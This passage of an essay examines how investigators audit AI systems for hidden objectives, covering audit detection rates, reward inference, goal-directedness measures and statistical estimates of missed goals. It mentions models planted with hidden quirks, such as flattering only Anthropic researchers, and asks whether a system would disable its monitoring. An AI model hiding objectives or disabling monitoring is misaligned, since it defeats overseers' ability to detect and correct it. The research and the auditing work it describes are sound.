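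Researchers can count the misses in these tests because they know what they planted. Even their list of quirks is incomplete, because Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the ones the original model already had. No such list exists for a deployed model. Suppose an investigator puts the chance that a model has a hidden objective at 10%, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit detects 58% of hidden objectives and finds nothing, the chance falls to 0.042/0.942, or about 4.5%. With a detection rate of 22.2%, it falls only to about 8%. Nobody knows which rate applies to a deployed model. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that deliberately planted behaviours may be easier to find than those that emerge more diffusely in training, although a stronger investigator than Haiku might also find more.

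### Inferring a reward from a language model's text

Inverse reinforcement learning is a more mathematical way to generate goal hypotheses. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) used a known reward to train two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language. They then tried to recover the reward by comparing text the models produced before and after this training. The recovered rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with accuracies of 84% and 89%.

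The researchers already knew that the reward concerned toxicity and chose examples that differed in toxicity, so the experiment tests whether the method can recover a goal when someone knows roughly what to look for. Even so, the result was ambiguous. Training for 60 rounds produced 60 reward functions, and eight of them classified the text about equally well but assigned quite different rewards, with some mainly punishing toxic text and others mainly rewarding harmless text. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as a strength because a developer can choose the reward that suits a purpose, but it is a problem for an auditor, who wants to know what the model will do.

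*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) keeps a probability distribution over reward functions instead of choosing one. A text's reward is a weighted sum of features computed by a fixed network. Each weight starts with a bell-shaped distribution around zero. Each comparison between a text from the trained model and one from the original then makes some values of the weights more probable. Bou and colleagues process the comparisons in rounds and check that the distribution narrows. They treat widening as a warning that the evidence conflicts.

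A distribution over possible objectives is more informative than a single estimate, but a narrow distribution doesn't show that the answer is right. More comparisons will usually narrow the distribution even if the model's real objective depends on something that the chosen features leave out.

### Why the set of possible goals is undefined

Researchers have not agreed on what a goal is inside a neural network. They can inspect all of a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but no known rule translates the weights into a list of goals. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, point out that attempts to find goals in a network's internal states or infer them from its behaviour both assume that someone can enumerate the goals.

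They also doubt that anyone can say what makes two goals distinct. A player who wins a tennis match may have wanted to win, to win by a certain margin, or to win within a certain time. One can always add another condition, so the list has to stop at some level of detail. As a practical substitute for a canonical form, Pope and colleagues group hypotheses whose scores are correlated across the same set of responses. This removes many duplicates, but it can also merge goals, such as reaching the green door and reaching the nearest door, that differ only on prompts outside the set.

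A language model's objective may change with its context. Pope and colleagues gave their model a new persona by changing its instructions but not its weights. One AuditBench model gives only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. A complete list would therefore have to cover combinations of weights and prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or word fragments), there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts.

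Sometimes no single objective describes the behaviour well. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to open chests in a maze where every chest required a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key made sense. In the test, keys outnumbered chests two to one, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory display. Langosco and colleagues describe its objective as collecting as many keys as possible, while sometimes visiting chests. This is a reasonable summary, but it does not explain why the agent visits chests at some times and not others.

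An investigator also needs a model of how the system acts on its goal. Langosco and colleagues mention a more direct alternative to the usual noisy model, which is to train a new network on each candidate reward and observe how it behaves, but they call this intractable. The method would also predict the behaviour of a network trained on a goal, and their own experiments show that such a network may not pursue that goal.

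Only the fourth of the five conditions for a complete list, a practical way to check each hypothesis, comes close to holding for trained neural networks. An investigator can often write prompts that test for a proposed behaviour, but these tests cannot rule out a goal that affects behaviour only in situations nobody has tried.

### Goals as predictions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's view avoids some of these difficulties. He holds that ascribing a goal to a system is justified to the extent that it helps predict what the system does, so there is no need to ask where the goal is stored. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical measure based on this idea.

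Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and cheese lies on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction based on "wants cheese" gives that direction a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability given to the mouse's actual choice is then

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.

Guessing at random gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, measures how much the goal improves the prediction. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum, and one that moves at random scores 0.

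This approach sometimes yields a complete list. If the only variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, the mouse can prefer getting it, prefer not getting it, or be indifferent. These are the only three possible goals because the measure ignores the size of the preference. But the investigator has to choose the variable, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that the score may be misleadingly low if the system pursues something nobody thought to measure. They also say the measure reveals little about a language model's own text, because any system with fixed responses is perfectly directed towards producing them.

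The goal that best predicts an agent's behaviour may also differ from the one that produced it. In a small grid world, MacDermott and colleagues calculated the best policy for reaching any of several goal squares. This policy always went to the nearest ones, so a narrower goal that rewarded only those squares also predicted it well. If someone blocked the nearest squares, the two goals would predict different behaviour, because an agent with the wider goal would go to another goal square.

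*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that compact descriptions of goals fit language models. The researchers sampled the models' preferences independently and found them highly coherent, more so in larger models. A single utility function, which gives every outcome a number, therefore summarised many choices. They conclude that value systems have emerged in these models in a meaningful sense.

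If this holds, investigators have some reason to describe goals with utility functions, a reason that the axioms of rational choice alone could not provide. They still wouldn't have a complete list of possible goals, because a utility function fitted to a set of outcomes doesn't cover outcomes that nobody included. A model that expresses consistent preferences when asked may also act differently during a long task. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that a measure of goal-directedness only shows how well a formal model fits the system. A good fit is enough to predict behavior in similar situations, but certifying a system as harmless means predicting what it will do in new ones.

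### Complete lists of coarse classes

An investigator can easily get a complete list of possibilities by asking yes-or-no questions. For the CoinRun agent, the questions could be whether it changes course when the coin moves and whether it stops at a wall it could pass through. The two answers place every agent in one of four classes, whatever its goal and even if it has none. The actual agent usually does neither, but its class includes "go right", "get as far as possible from the start" and many goals that nobody has described.

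With n yes-or-no questions there are up to 2ⁿ classes, and every possibility falls into one of them. It is hard to find out which class a system belongs to. For example, the question "Would it disable its monitoring in some situation?" divides all systems into two groups. Observing a system do this once establishes that the answer is yes, but no finite number of tests can establish that it never would.

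### An entry for "none of these"

Investigators can also add an entry for everything they haven't listed. Langosco and colleagues did something similar in a small grid world. They listed one goal for every square the agent could reach and added a second category, "device", for policies that weren't pursuing any goal. They calculated a 99.99% probability that an agent heading for the goal's old location was pursuing a goal, compared with 7% for an agent that had only memorised one route and got stuck elsewhere.

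The device category worked because they could specify how a device would behave. An investigator can't derive definite predictions from a goal that nobody has thought of. Suppose someone investigating the warehouse robot assigns "green door" and "nearest door" a probability of 45% each and "none of these" 10%. There are three doors. Under each listed goal, the robot has a 98% chance of going to the matching door and a 1% chance of going to each of the other two. Under "none of these", it has a one in three chance of going to each door. If the robot goes to a door that is neither green nor nearest, the probability of "none of these" rises to 0.0333/0.0423, or about 79%, as it should.

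But suppose the robot is actually heading for the brightest door, which in training was always also the green and nearest one. After ten deliveries there, the probability of "none of these" falls to about one in 430,000, even though that is the correct answer. The entry gives a warning only when the robot's behaviour departs from the listed goals, which is too late if the first departure does the harm.

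### Systems with a readable objective

Developers could instead build a system around an objective they can read. For example, a planner can calculate the consequences of its possible actions and choose the action that scores highest on a written reward function. The code that GRACE produces could serve as such a function. Nobody then has to infer the objective from the system's behaviour.

This works only if the system uses the written function to choose every action. The CoinRun reward was readable, but it was used only to train the network, which then learned something else. A planner that relies on a trained network to suggest actions or estimate future rewards could have the same problem. Even a pure planner can behave unexpectedly if its model of the world is wrong or the written reward has consequences that nobody foresaw.

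### Estimating what a proposer has left out

Statistics can help an investigator decide when to stop asking for hypotheses. Suppose a language model makes 100 independent proposals about a system's goal, and 12 of them occur only once. Under the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, the chance that the next proposal will be new is about 12%. The reasoning is that any one of the 100 proposals can be treated as the next to arrive. It would be new only if none of the other 99 matched it, which is true of 12 of the 100 proposals.

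If only three of 1,000 proposals occur once, the estimate is 0.3%, and the investigator has little reason to continue with the same proposer. The calculation needs a rule for when two proposals count as the same. If "collect the coin" and "pick up the coin" count as different goals, the estimate will be too high.

A more serious limitation is that the estimate depends on which goals the model tends to propose. Suppose a model answers "get the coin" 60 times and "go right" 40 times. No answer occurs only once, so the estimate is zero, even though the model has never proposed "go to the wall". The estimate cannot account for goals that the model is unable to propose.

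Using two proposers helps a little, because comparing their lists gives an estimate of how many goals both missed. Suppose one suggests 40 different goals, the other suggests 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second has then found half of the first one's goals. If the two are independent, its 30 goals should also be about half of all the goals they could find, so the total is about 60. Together they have found 50, so about ten remain. But language models that learned from similar text tend to overlook the same goals, so their lists overlap more than independent lists would, and the estimate is too low.
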